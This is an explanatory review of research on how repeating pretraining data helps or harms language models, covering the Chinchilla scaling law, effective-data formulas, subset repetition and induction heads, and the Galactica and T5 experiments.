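# Research on the harms and value of repeated training data

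## What does it mean to repeat training data, and why was it avoided?

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, developers run a very large collection of text through the model and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. One full pass over the collection is called an epoch. In the early 2020s most developers stopped after a single epoch, so the model trained on each piece of text once. But Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of good text. Training for several epochs is now widespread. Between 2022 and 2024 several research groups measured how much repetition harms a model, and some found severe damage while others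 found almost none.

Most of these studies judge a model by its held-out loss, the average prediction error on text that the developers kept out of training. The error on the training text is a poor guide because a model can reduce it by memorising that text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that the models that repeated their data most had the lowest training loss and the highest held-out loss. This is called overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training text so closely that its predictions on other text get worse.

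"Repeating data" can mean training on the entire dataset for several epochs (whole-corpus repetition) or training on a small part of it many times and the rest once (subset repetition). Subset repetition happens by accident when there are many copies of the same page on the web, and on purpose when developers give extra weight to a source they trust.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, describe two baselines for judging a run that repeats data. The fresh-data baseline is a model of the same size, trained with the same compute, for which every token is new. The gap between it and the repeated run measures how much is lost by repeating data instead of using new data. The same-data baseline trains only once on the same unique tokens (tokens counted once, however often the model trains on them), so it uses less compute. This comparison is relevant to a developer who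 has no more text and must decide whether to keep training. A repeated run can easily do worse than the fresh-data baseline but better than the same-data one.

### Compute and the Chinchilla law

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Processing a token takes the same amount of compute each time, so an 8.7-billion-parameter model that processes 178 billion tokens needs about 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, whether or not those tokens are new.

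How best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text was the subject of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, set by the unpredictability of language itself. The second term is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the third is the loss added by too little training data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With compute fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, which shrinks the second term but increases the third, so the lowest loss comes from balancing the two. Because α and β are close to each other, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly the same as budgets grow, so a model twice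 as large should train on twice as many tokens. The estimated optimum was 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.5 trillion for a 67-billion-parameter model, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times larger and had used the same compute on far less text.

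The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the law's form. If α and β are equal, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α). Muennighoff and colleagues refitted the law for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and got A = 521, B = 1,488 and an exponent of 0.353, which gives a ratio of just under 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives almost the same relation between the constants, B ≈ 2.85A at an exponent of about 0.35. The constants vary with the data, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better data lowered the best ratio. Developers often go far beyond the best ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and this takes still more text.

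### The early case for one epoch

Before 2020, language models were commonly trained for many epochs. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, listed 100 epochs for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, another early language model, and argued that this wasted compute. Because collecting more web text was cheap compared with training, he proposed enlarging the dataset until no sample was repeated. Each training sample would then in effect be a fresh draw from the whole distribution of text, which the test set also comes from, so the model would have nothing to overfit to. On this view, regularisation (techniques such as dropout that limit overfitting) only slows training.

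His main experiment trained a 45-million-parameter model for 65,000 steps, either ten times over 45 million tokens or once over 450 million. The one-epoch run needed only 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the ten-epoch run, a 3.3-fold speed-up. With an 18-million-parameter model, the speed-up was 1.9-fold. This was a harsh test of repetition, because the repeated run in the main experiment had one unique token per parameter, a twentieth of the amount later recommended under the Chinchilla law. The experiment also compared repetition only with fresh data, so it doesn't show what to do when the other 405 million tokens are unavailable.

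The same year Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, tested repetition at much higher counts. Their model, T5, trained on about 34 billion tokens of C4 without repeating any. For comparison they cut C4 down to between 537 million and 8 million tokens and repeated what was left until the total was again 34 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on standard language tasks and scored it (higher is better):

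| Unique tokens | Repeats | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | none | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.87 | 80.97 | 72.03 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.62 | 79.78 | 69.97 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 76.27 | 64.76 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 70.92 | 59.29 |

Repeating the data 64 times did little harm, and two of these three scores even rose slightly. Repeating it 1,024 times did clear harm. Training loss fell as the dataset shrank, which suggested that the model was memorising the data. The result does not carry over directly to models that predict the next token. T5's training task is partly random, so the problem can differ each time a passage is repeated, and fine-tuning may hide differences that held-out loss would reveal. Raffel and colleagues concluded that some repetition might be harmless, but they still recommended large datasets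 wherever possible because unlabelled text was cheap and easy to obtain.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which became the standard tool for planning training runs, assumed a single epoch. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in what they called the "infinite data regime", with fewer training tokens than the corpus contained. They left multiple epochs to future work, so the law does not estimate the value of repeated passes over the data. Yet over its 1.4 trillion training tokens, their final model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through MassiveWeb, the web collection that supplied 45% of its training text, 1.24 times.

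### What Muennighoff et al. measured

By 2023, the one-epoch rule was becoming hard to follow as models grew. MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, had trained on 270 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that, under the Chinchilla law, it should have trained on 11 trillion, which is more than 30 terabytes of text and far more than most languages have. So they measured the value of repeated data directly, and their study became the reference point for most later work.

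They trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens. They repeated the whole corpus, whereas Hernandez et al. (2022) had repeated a small part of theirs and found marked damage. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones. They reshuffled the data after each epoch and did not stop runs early, so that they could observe any overfitting. In the central experiments, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied only the share of unique tokens, from all of them (one epoch) down to about one in 44. The one-epoch run in each series served as its fresh-data baseline.

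The largest model in these series had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. When it was trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than when every token was new. Its average score on 19 language tasks was 26.8, against 26.2 for the fresh-data run. These were single runs and the scores are noisy (the three-epoch model scored 24.3), but the 2.8-billion-parameter series, which had five runs per setting, showed a similar pattern. Its average scores were 20.9 for one epoch, 20.6 for four, 19.2 for fourteen and 14.1 for forty-four.

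How small is half a percent? With the constants for C4, the Chinchilla law puts the loss of the 8.7-billion-parameter model at about 2.19 after one pass over 178 billion tokens. Of this, 1.87 is the floor that no model can get under, and only about 0.16 comes from limited data. Half a percent of the total is 0.011, or some 7% of the data term, and removing about a sixth of the fresh tokens would raise the loss by as much. So four epochs were cheap, though not quite free. Against the same-data baseline they look very good. For a single pass over 44 billion tokens the law predicts a loss of about 2.29, which means that the three extra passes delivered nearly nine tenths of the improvement that fresh text would have brought. (These are estimates from the fitted law, and no one measured the 44-billion-token run.)

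### The effective-data formula

To predict such results, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law and replaced its token count D with an effective count D′, the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as the repeated data. They started from a simple assumption: each further pass over a token is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. If a pass keeps 75% of the value of the previous one, five epochs are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or about 3.05 epochs of fresh data. Replacing this sum with a smooth approximation gives

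D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − exp(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs minus one, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast the value fades. With no repeats, R is zero and D′ equals U. When R is small compared with R\*, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed, so repeats count almost as fresh. As R grows, D′ levels off at U·(1 + R\*).

Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.4, which means that each pass keeps about 94% of the value of the one before. With R\* rounded to 15, the formula gives:

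| Epochs | Worth in epochs of fresh data | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 44 | 15.1 | 33% |
| no limit | 16 | approaches 0 |

The team describe R\* as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, which a reader could easily take too literally. At R\*, after 15 repetitions, the repeated tokens are worth on average 63% of fresh ones, and one further pass is worth 37%. The value of a further pass drops to one half earlier, after about 10 repetitions, and the average drops to one half later, after about 24.

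The value of 15 for R\* also depends on how the formula treats model size. The full formula has a second saturating term, for parameters, because a model much too large for its unique data gains little from its extra size. That term has its own constant, 5.3, and the team fitted the two constants together. When they let only the data term saturate, R\* came out at 2.9, and four epochs would then count as 2.9 epochs of fresh data instead of 3.7. That fit was only slightly worse (an R² of 0.74 against 0.78). Using 15 without the parameter term therefore overestimates the value of repetition for models that are large relative to their data.

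A more serious limit is that D′ can only rise or level off as epochs are added. The formula therefore predicts that further training never raises the loss, and that a repeated run never does worse than one epoch on the same unique tokens. Both predictions fail in real runs. In the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through, although the formula treats those epochs as equivalent to 15 epochs of fresh data. The team knew this and removed such runs from the fit where they could identify them. They argued that a developer can stop training when the loss starts to rise, and they expected better regularisation to prevent the rise. That is fair as advice on when to stop, but the formula still cannot predict the rise.

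Later experiments have found the same problem with the formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss rises after too many repeats, where the formula predicts a plateau, and Lovelace and colleagues found the formula's predictions too optimistic at high epoch counts. Chai and Xiong could check the bound directly because many of their repeated runs had a matching one-epoch run on the same number of unique tokens. About a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the matching one-epoch run, and nearly all of these combined many epochs with little unique data per parameter.

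The formula also applies only when the whole corpus is repeated, with every token repeated the same number of times. Muennighoff and colleagues thought it might need another parameter for the fraction repeated if one part of a dataset is seen many times and the rest once, and possibly one for when in training the repeats occur.

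## Why can repeating a small part of the data do so much damage?

A year before Muennighoff and colleagues published their formula, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported far more damage from subset repetition.

The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90 billion of these were unique and the other 10 billion came from repeating a small random sample of the corpus. Reaching 10 billion takes ten passes over a sample of 1 billion tokens or a thousand passes over a sample of 10 million, so the team could vary the repeat count without changing the share of training spent on repeats. They measured damage as a drop in effective model size. A model with an effective size of 400 million parameters has the same held-out loss as a 400-million-parameter model trained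 only on unique text.

Repeating a sample of 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training total, about 100 times did the most harm to an 800-million-parameter model, raising its loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating a larger sample a few times did much less harm, as did repeating a tiny sample a very large number of times.

Leaving the repeated tokens out would have been much better. Under the Chinchilla law with the C4 constants, cutting the data from 100 billion to 90 billion tokens raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats (a nat is the usual unit of loss, based on natural logarithms). Hernandez and colleagues put the gap between an 800-million and a 400-million-parameter model at roughly 0.2 nats.

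### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Their explanation is that memorising the sample can lower the training loss even while it makes the model worse on all other text. They used round numbers: a loss of 2.0 nats per token for the 800-million-parameter model, 2.2 for one half that size, and 0 for text that a model has memorised perfectly. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth and its performance on the rest falls to that of the smaller one, its average training loss is

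0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0. Training minimises this average, so it favours memorisation, although the loss on new text is now 2.2.

The break-even loss on the other text is 2.0/0.9, or about 2.22, so memorisation lowers the average training loss as long as it raises loss on that text by less than 0.22 nats. With 3% repeated tokens instead of 10%, the limit falls to 0.06 nats. The measured damage is also smaller at 3%, where even the worst repeat count cut effective model size by a factor of at most 1.15.

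The repeat count matters because repetition does the most damage when the model can memorise the repeated text but uses much of its capacity to do so. If a run repeats 5 billion tokens twice, the model probably lacks the capacity to memorise them, and two passes are too few anyway. If it repeats 10 million tokens a thousand times, the model memorises them easily and has most of its capacity left. Both conditions are met between these extremes. In support of this, the damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which developers can watch for as a warning sign. But Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how many parameters the memorised text took up, so the explanation about capacity is still a hypothesis.

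Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, according to research summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025), so the most damaging number of repeats should fall as models grow, and it did. With 1,220 repeats, the worst-affected models had 10 million to 100 million parameters and performed as if they were 0.55 times their real size, while a model with 1 billion parameters performed as if it were 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, the damage was greatest in models of about 1 billion parameters.

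When repeats make up most of the training data, the damage is visible within a single run. With 90% repeated data and between 100 and 10,000 repeats, the held-out loss of some 800-million-parameter models fell as usual, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The loss probably rises while the model is memorising the repeated text and falls afterwards because that text then produces almost no further updates, so the model learns mostly from the unique text. With 50% repeated data, the loss had a long plateau instead of a rise.

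### Induction heads and copying

Hernandez and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the models. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a passage contains the name "Potters", which the model reads as the two tokens "Pot" and "ters", and "Pot" then appears again. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, describe a circuit of two layers that completes the name:

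1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The position of "ters" now holds the information that "Pot" came just before.
2. At the second "Pot", the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position whose record matches the current token. That is the position of "ters".
3. The induction head raises the score of "ters" as the next token.

The circuit works on any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data. This kind of copying is therefore a form of generalisation, and Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether memorisation harms it.

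One test of copying measured the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the worst repeat count, models copied as if they were 3 times smaller, while their overall held-out loss was that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller. The damage was more extreme in two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data. Normally, a model predicts each further copy of the paragraph better than the last, but at the worst repeat count extra copies did not help these models at all. The same thing happened with a 125-character excerpt, so the length of the text was not the cause.

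A second test, prefix matching, measures step 2 of the circuit directly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) defines the score using a random sequence of tokens that is fed to the model twice. The score is a head's average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. Because the sequence is random, memorised text does not help. At 3% repeated data, the scores fell on average as if the models were 1.47 times smaller (Hernandez and colleagues also give a figure of 2), which is again more than the 1.15 for overall loss. Unlike the damage to copying, the damage to prefix matching was not disproportionate at every share of repeated data.

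The failure is clearest in individual predictions. Hernandez and colleagues compared two very small models, each with a single attention layer, on the *Harry Potter* paragraph. At the last three appearances of "Potters", the model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the model trained with 10% repeated data gave it less than 4%. Results for two-layer models were more mixed. The repeated-data model did slightly better on some names but far worse on variants of a name. Inside the word "unDursleyish", it gave the token "ley" a probability of 0.4%, compared with 68% for the other model.

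The harm also outlasted pretraining. The team took an 800-million-parameter model pretrained with the worst repeat count and fine-tuned it on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated text, yet it performed like a model 1.6 times smaller than one trained on Python from scratch. This loss required extreme repetition. The paper gives the share of repeated data as 50% in one place and 90% in another, and at 90% the model's effective size had already fallen by a factor of 73 before fine-tuning.

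### Is the damage to induction heads the cause?

Hernandez and colleagues showed that copying, prefix matching and overall loss get worse together, but they did not repair the induction heads in a damaged model to see whether its loss recovered. They also checked whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, using logit attribution, which measures how much each head directly adds to the predicted token's score. They found no clear evidence for either.

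Induction heads may not be the root of the problem. Double descent also appeared in their own small models with one attention layer, and an induction head normally needs two. The "Potters" example comes from one of these models, which copies by a simpler method. So the loss can peak and copying can fail even in a model without induction heads.

Later work has tested parts of this account. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that disabling the strongest induction head harms copying in small open models, so the heads do contribute to it. But disabling the MLP block in the same layer (the part that processes each position separately) did as much harm or more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The exercises made induction heads more active, but the models did not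 become consistently better at learning from examples in the prompt. Removing the most active induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones. A head's score is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the model depends on it, which weakens the inference from lower prefix-matching scores to worse performance. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models with a separate copying component copied better than ordinary ones despite having far fewer induction heads.

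Repetition can even help such circuits form. In a toy recall task, Zucchet and colleagues made a few tokens recur more often across training examples, and the model learned the task up to twice as fast, though too much repetition led to overfitting. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) used nearly the same design as Hernandez and colleagues on mathematics problems such as finding the greatest common divisor, repeating a small random subset and sampling the rest normally. The models learned faster and performed better. These tasks follow exact rules and natural text mostly does not, so the results don't contradict the damage that Hernandez and colleagues measured. But they do show that repeating a subset doesn't always push a model from generalisation to memorisation.

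### The experiment with Chinchilla budgets

Hernandez and colleagues trained their models before the Chinchilla law appeared and used 100 billion tokens for each, regardless of size. That is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model and tens of thousands for the smallest. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used the same design but with token budgets that grow with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, mostly on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, and again drew 10% of the tokens from a repeated pool.

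The loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. The peak was near 1,400 repeats of about 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and near 155 repeats of about 4.5 million tokens for the largest. Training for longer or shorter hardly changed where the peak occurred. At the peaks, the loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than with unique data.

These percentages look small, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted them into compute. They fitted a curve to the runs without repetition:

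L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.317)

The curve gives the compute that a run on unique data would need to reach the same loss as a repeated run. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the repeated run's compute that using unique data would have saved. At 20 tokens per parameter and the worst repeat count, it was 19% for the 34-million-parameter model and 33% for the 344-million-parameter model. These figures are large because the curve is shallow. Only the part of the loss above the floor of 2.365 falls as compute increases, and it falls slowly, so raising that part by about 14% is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the repeated tokens had been useless but harmless, about 10% of the compute would have been wasted.

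The exact percentages are uncertain because the curve has three constants fitted to six runs, and the team trained each setting only once. The intermediate peak is better supported, because it appeared at every model size.

### A linear model with the same peak

Chudnovsky and colleagues then reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads at all. In their model, each example has many features and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them, but the learner can use only the first m. The features it cannot use act as noise. The training set has n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each. The expected test loss is

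‖β_out‖² · [1 + tr(B⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)B⁻¹)], where B = C_u + rC_d

Here ‖β_out‖² is the strength of the hidden signal, C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The important difference is between r and r². The noise in r different examples would be independent and would partly cancel, but r copies of one example carry the same noise, so their errors add up in full.

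When the repeated examples are copied very many times, the learner has to fit them as closely as it can. If the number of repeated examples, d, is far below m, the learner can fit their noise exactly and still have most of its m coefficients free for the unique examples. If d is far above m, it cannot fit them all, and their noise averages out. Test loss peaks when d is close to m, because fitting the noise then takes up nearly all the coefficients. The peak moves to a larger repeated pool as m grows, as it did with larger language models.

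This makes the capacity explanation more plausible and gives induction heads a smaller role. Losing them may be one effect of memorisation rather than the reason that the loss peaks. However, linear regression is only an analogy that leaves out how language models learn over time, and Chudnovsky and colleagues did not measure induction heads in their language models.

### What happens in much larger models?

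Both teams found that the repeat count that does the most harm is lower for larger models, and both extrapolated this trend far beyond their data. Hernandez and colleagues predicted that repeating data only twice could noticeably harm a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Their prediction assumed 100 billion training tokens, and they said longer training would probably reduce the damage.

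Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the most damaging repeat count as 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^(−0.96), where N is the number of parameters. The formula gives a single repeat at about 62 billion parameters and 0.4 repeats for GPT-3, which is impossible. They warn against using the formula as an exact prediction for very large models and read it as a sign that the capacity to memorise grows faster than compute. Their fit does not quite support that reading, because the most damaging pool grows as compute to the power 0.93, slightly slower than compute. The pool does grow much faster than the number of training tokens, which is why the formula eventually breaks down.

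The exponent also depends on whether the parameter count includes embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. Chudnovsky and colleagues include them. Embeddings make up most of their smallest model, which has only 4.9 million other parameters, while their largest has 169 million besides embeddings. Hernandez and colleagues appear to have left embeddings out, since their smallest model has only 1.5 million parameters despite a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Without embeddings, the peaks of the smallest and largest models in the Chudnovsky study give an exponent of about −0.62. That is close to the result in the Hernandez study, where the harmful repeat count falls roughly as the inverse square root of model size. It also puts the peak for GPT-3 at about two repeats. The match could easily be luck, as it rests on two peaks and a thousandfold extrapolation.

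Evidence at intermediate model sizes is limited, and the results depend on the experiment's design. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed general web text with a fixed pool of 100 million specialised tokens, which supplied 80% of training. On mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes over the pool beat 8 for a 50-million-parameter model. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats and needed half the training. But they cite a concurrent study in which the best repeat count rose slightly with model size when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

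### Near-duplicates

Developers remove exact copies from their data before training, but this can leave in texts that have the same meaning in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that such texts can act as copies for a capable model, even if they share few words. They took 1,000 web documents, translated or otherwise altered each one, and compared the gradients, the directions in which each version would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, a document and its translation often gave gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models the gradients were consistently more alike, so training on both versions teaches such a model less than training on two different documents.

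Large collections also contain more near-duplicates than you would predict from small ones. Kazdan and colleagues took about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated collection and represented them as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. As the number of documents grew, the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour shrank at a predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of synthetic text, this change came at about a tenth of the size.

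The training experiment by Kazdan and colleagues is weaker evidence for the claim. Their models were too small to recognise shared meaning, so the team used exact copies as a stand-in and drew documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely affected the smallest models but did more harm as model size increased. However, the larger models also trained on more tokens, so they went through the same pool more often. An exact copy also gives the same gradient as the original whether the model is weak or strong, so this experiment cannot show that near-duplicates become more harmful as models improve. The team acknowledges that large models may respond differently to texts that share only their meaning, and proposes training large models on data from which such texts have been removed.

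## Why did some models gain from repeated epochs while others got worse?

Studies that repeated the whole corpus also had conflicting results. In 2022 Meta reported that its Galactica models kept improving over four epochs. A year later, a study of T5 models found that repetition made them worse.

### Galactica's four epochs

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe a family of five language models for science, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The team selected its sources for quality instead of crawling the web widely. The corpus had only 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers. The team trained the models on 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs.

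Held-out loss fell over four epochs at every model size. Only the 120-billion-parameter model began to overfit. Its loss rose sharply on every type of source at the start of the fifth epoch, and the team stopped training there. This model and the 30-billion-parameter one also showed double descent, which grew stronger with each epoch. The team also tested the models on 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Most of these tasks were unrelated to science, and the scores showed no sign of overfitting after four epochs.

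Taylor and colleagues had not expected their model to gain from repeated epochs, given the damage that Hernandez et al. had reported. They guessed that a model may be able to extract more from each token of carefully selected text, or from each token of scientific text in particular. They tested neither guess and did not explain how either property would reduce overfitting.

Muennighoff and colleagues objected that Galactica was not compared with a model trained on fresh data, so the run shows that more epochs helped but not how much better new text would have been. The size of the improvement from more epochs is also uncertain, because Taylor and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell during that run, and lowering it usually reduces the loss by itself. Chai and Xiong found that comparing such intermediate checkpoints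 can give the wrong ranking of repetition strategies, so they trained a separate run for each epoch count.

### The T5 experiments

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, used a fresh-data baseline. They trained T5 models on about 34 billion, 537 million or 134 million unique tokens from C4 (2³⁵, 2²⁹ or 2²⁷) for 1, 64 or 256 epochs, respectively. Every run processed 2³⁵ tokens, so compute was the same for a given model size.

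T5-Base predicted hidden tokens in held-out text with 61.7% accuracy when trained for 256 epochs, compared with 64.6% when trained for one. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the 256-epoch model had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the one-epoch model. Yet the 256-epoch model's accuracy did not drop during training. If Xue and colleagues had compared it only with its own earlier checkpoints, as the Galactica team did with their model, they might have called the repetition harmless.

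Larger models fared worse. T5-XL, the largest, did worse on 2²⁷ unique tokens than the smaller T5-Large did on 2²⁹, although it used more compute. A larger model has more parameters and also needs more compute per token, so Xue and colleagues varied these separately:

- **Parameters:** Using each layer twice halved the number of parameters at the same compute, and repetition did less harm. A mixture-of-experts model, which has many parameters but uses only some of them on each token, overfitted badly.
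- **Compute:** Reusing layers to raise compute two- or fourfold, with the number of parameters fixed, did not clearly increase the harm.

An ordinary model with 784 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 701 million overfitted almost identically, although the second used 39% as much compute. This fits the idea that overfitting depends on a model's capacity to memorise.

Dataset size and the training task also mattered. When the team repeated 2²⁷ and 2²⁹ tokens the same number of times, the model overfitted the smaller set but did not get worse on the larger one. Training with UL2, a mixture of tasks that speeds up learning, increased the drop in F1 from 1.9 to 2.5 points, probably because the model also memorised faster.

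To test the guess that data quality had protected Galactica, Xue and colleagues trained for 256 epochs on 134 million tokens of Wikipedia instead of C4. The F1 score fell by 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 for C4. This counts against the guess, but the test was much harsher than Galactica's four epochs on 106 billion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues tested the same question at up to 16 epochs by switching from FineWeb, a web corpus, to a selection of its educational pages. Their measure of the harm per repetition changed by only 5%. Neither experiment tested scientific papers, so the other guess remains open.

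### Did dropout protect Galactica?

Dropout switches off a random part of a model's internal signals at each training step, which makes memorisation harder. In the 256-epoch T5-Base run, it raised accuracy from 61.7% to 62.9%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to repetition. With fresh data, it lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 63.6%. Xue and colleagues suspect that this drop is why GPT-3, Chinchilla and most other large models did not use dropout.

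Galactica used dropout at a rate of 0.1, and Xue and colleagues suggest that this could explain its success. This is plausible but untested, since Taylor and colleagues report no comparison run without dropout. Larger models may also need a higher dropout rate. T5-XL's accuracy still slipped late in training at a rate of 0.1, and rates of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best.

### One measure for the cost of repetition

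Chai and Xiong offer a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a fresh-data baseline. The extra loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = R·N/U

Here R is again the number of epochs minus one, N is the number of parameters, including embeddings, and U is the number of unique tokens. In words, z is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. The fitted cost is

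extra loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07

in bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling z roughly doubles the cost.

A model trained for four epochs on a total of 20 tokens per parameter has 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z = 3/5 = 0.6. The extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, or about 1% of the total loss of Chai and Xiong's models. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model had almost the same z, and repetition raised its measured loss by 0.5%.

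Chai and Xiong did not apply their formula to Galactica, so this calculation is only an illustration. With 3.25 extra epochs on 106 billion tokens, z is about 0.9 for the 30-billion-parameter model and about 3.7 for the 120-billion-parameter one. The same repetition should therefore harm the larger model over four times as much, and it was the only one to overfit.

In a second fit, Chai and Xiong estimate that the loss stops falling after about 4.5·(U/N)^0.51 epochs. For Galactica, this gives 8.6 epochs at 30 billion parameters and 4.2 at 120 billion. The second figure is close to when the largest model began to overfit. The match may be luck, because they fitted the formula to models with at most 2 billion parameters, trained on web text without dropout.

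For the T5 experiments, z correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overestimates its size. At 256 epochs on 2²⁷ tokens, T5-Large has a z of nearly 1,500, for which the formula predicts an extra loss of about 50 bits per byte. Guessing each byte at random would give a loss of only 8. The formula doesn't hold at such large values of z, and T5's partly random training task also makes repetition less harmful.

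### Why larger models sometimes tolerate repetition better

Whether larger models suffer more from repetition depends on how much unique data they get. Chai and Xiong tested three designs on web text:

| Held fixed as models grow | Change in z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Grows with model size | Best epoch count fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
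| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Shrinks slightly | Best epoch count stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Total tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a subset seen eight times | Shrinks slightly | Extra loss fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

In the last two designs, z shrinks only because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. Xue and colleagues kept the number of unique tokens fixed, so their larger models had fewer unique tokens per parameter and did worse. A developer who doubles both the model and its unique data can keep roughly the same number of epochs.

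Model size may still matter beyond its effect on z. In another set of runs on a mixture of sources, Chai and Xiong had to add a factor that lowered the penalty for repeating data in larger models. If that factor holds at Galactica's scale, the gap between its two largest models would be smaller than z alone implies.

### The type of text and the order of repeats

Some text can be repeated for fewer epochs than z would suggest before the model gets worse. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources. They ranked the sources by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are, which they calculated from how often each token occurs. Repetition raised the loss more on lower-entropy sources. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

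A likely reason is that a model soon learns the regular patterns in predictable text, so later passes mostly teach it the details of particular files. In support of this, the gap between loss on new text and loss on text already seen grew faster for lower-entropy sources. But Chai and Xiong did not test the cause, and the evidence comes from only seven sources.

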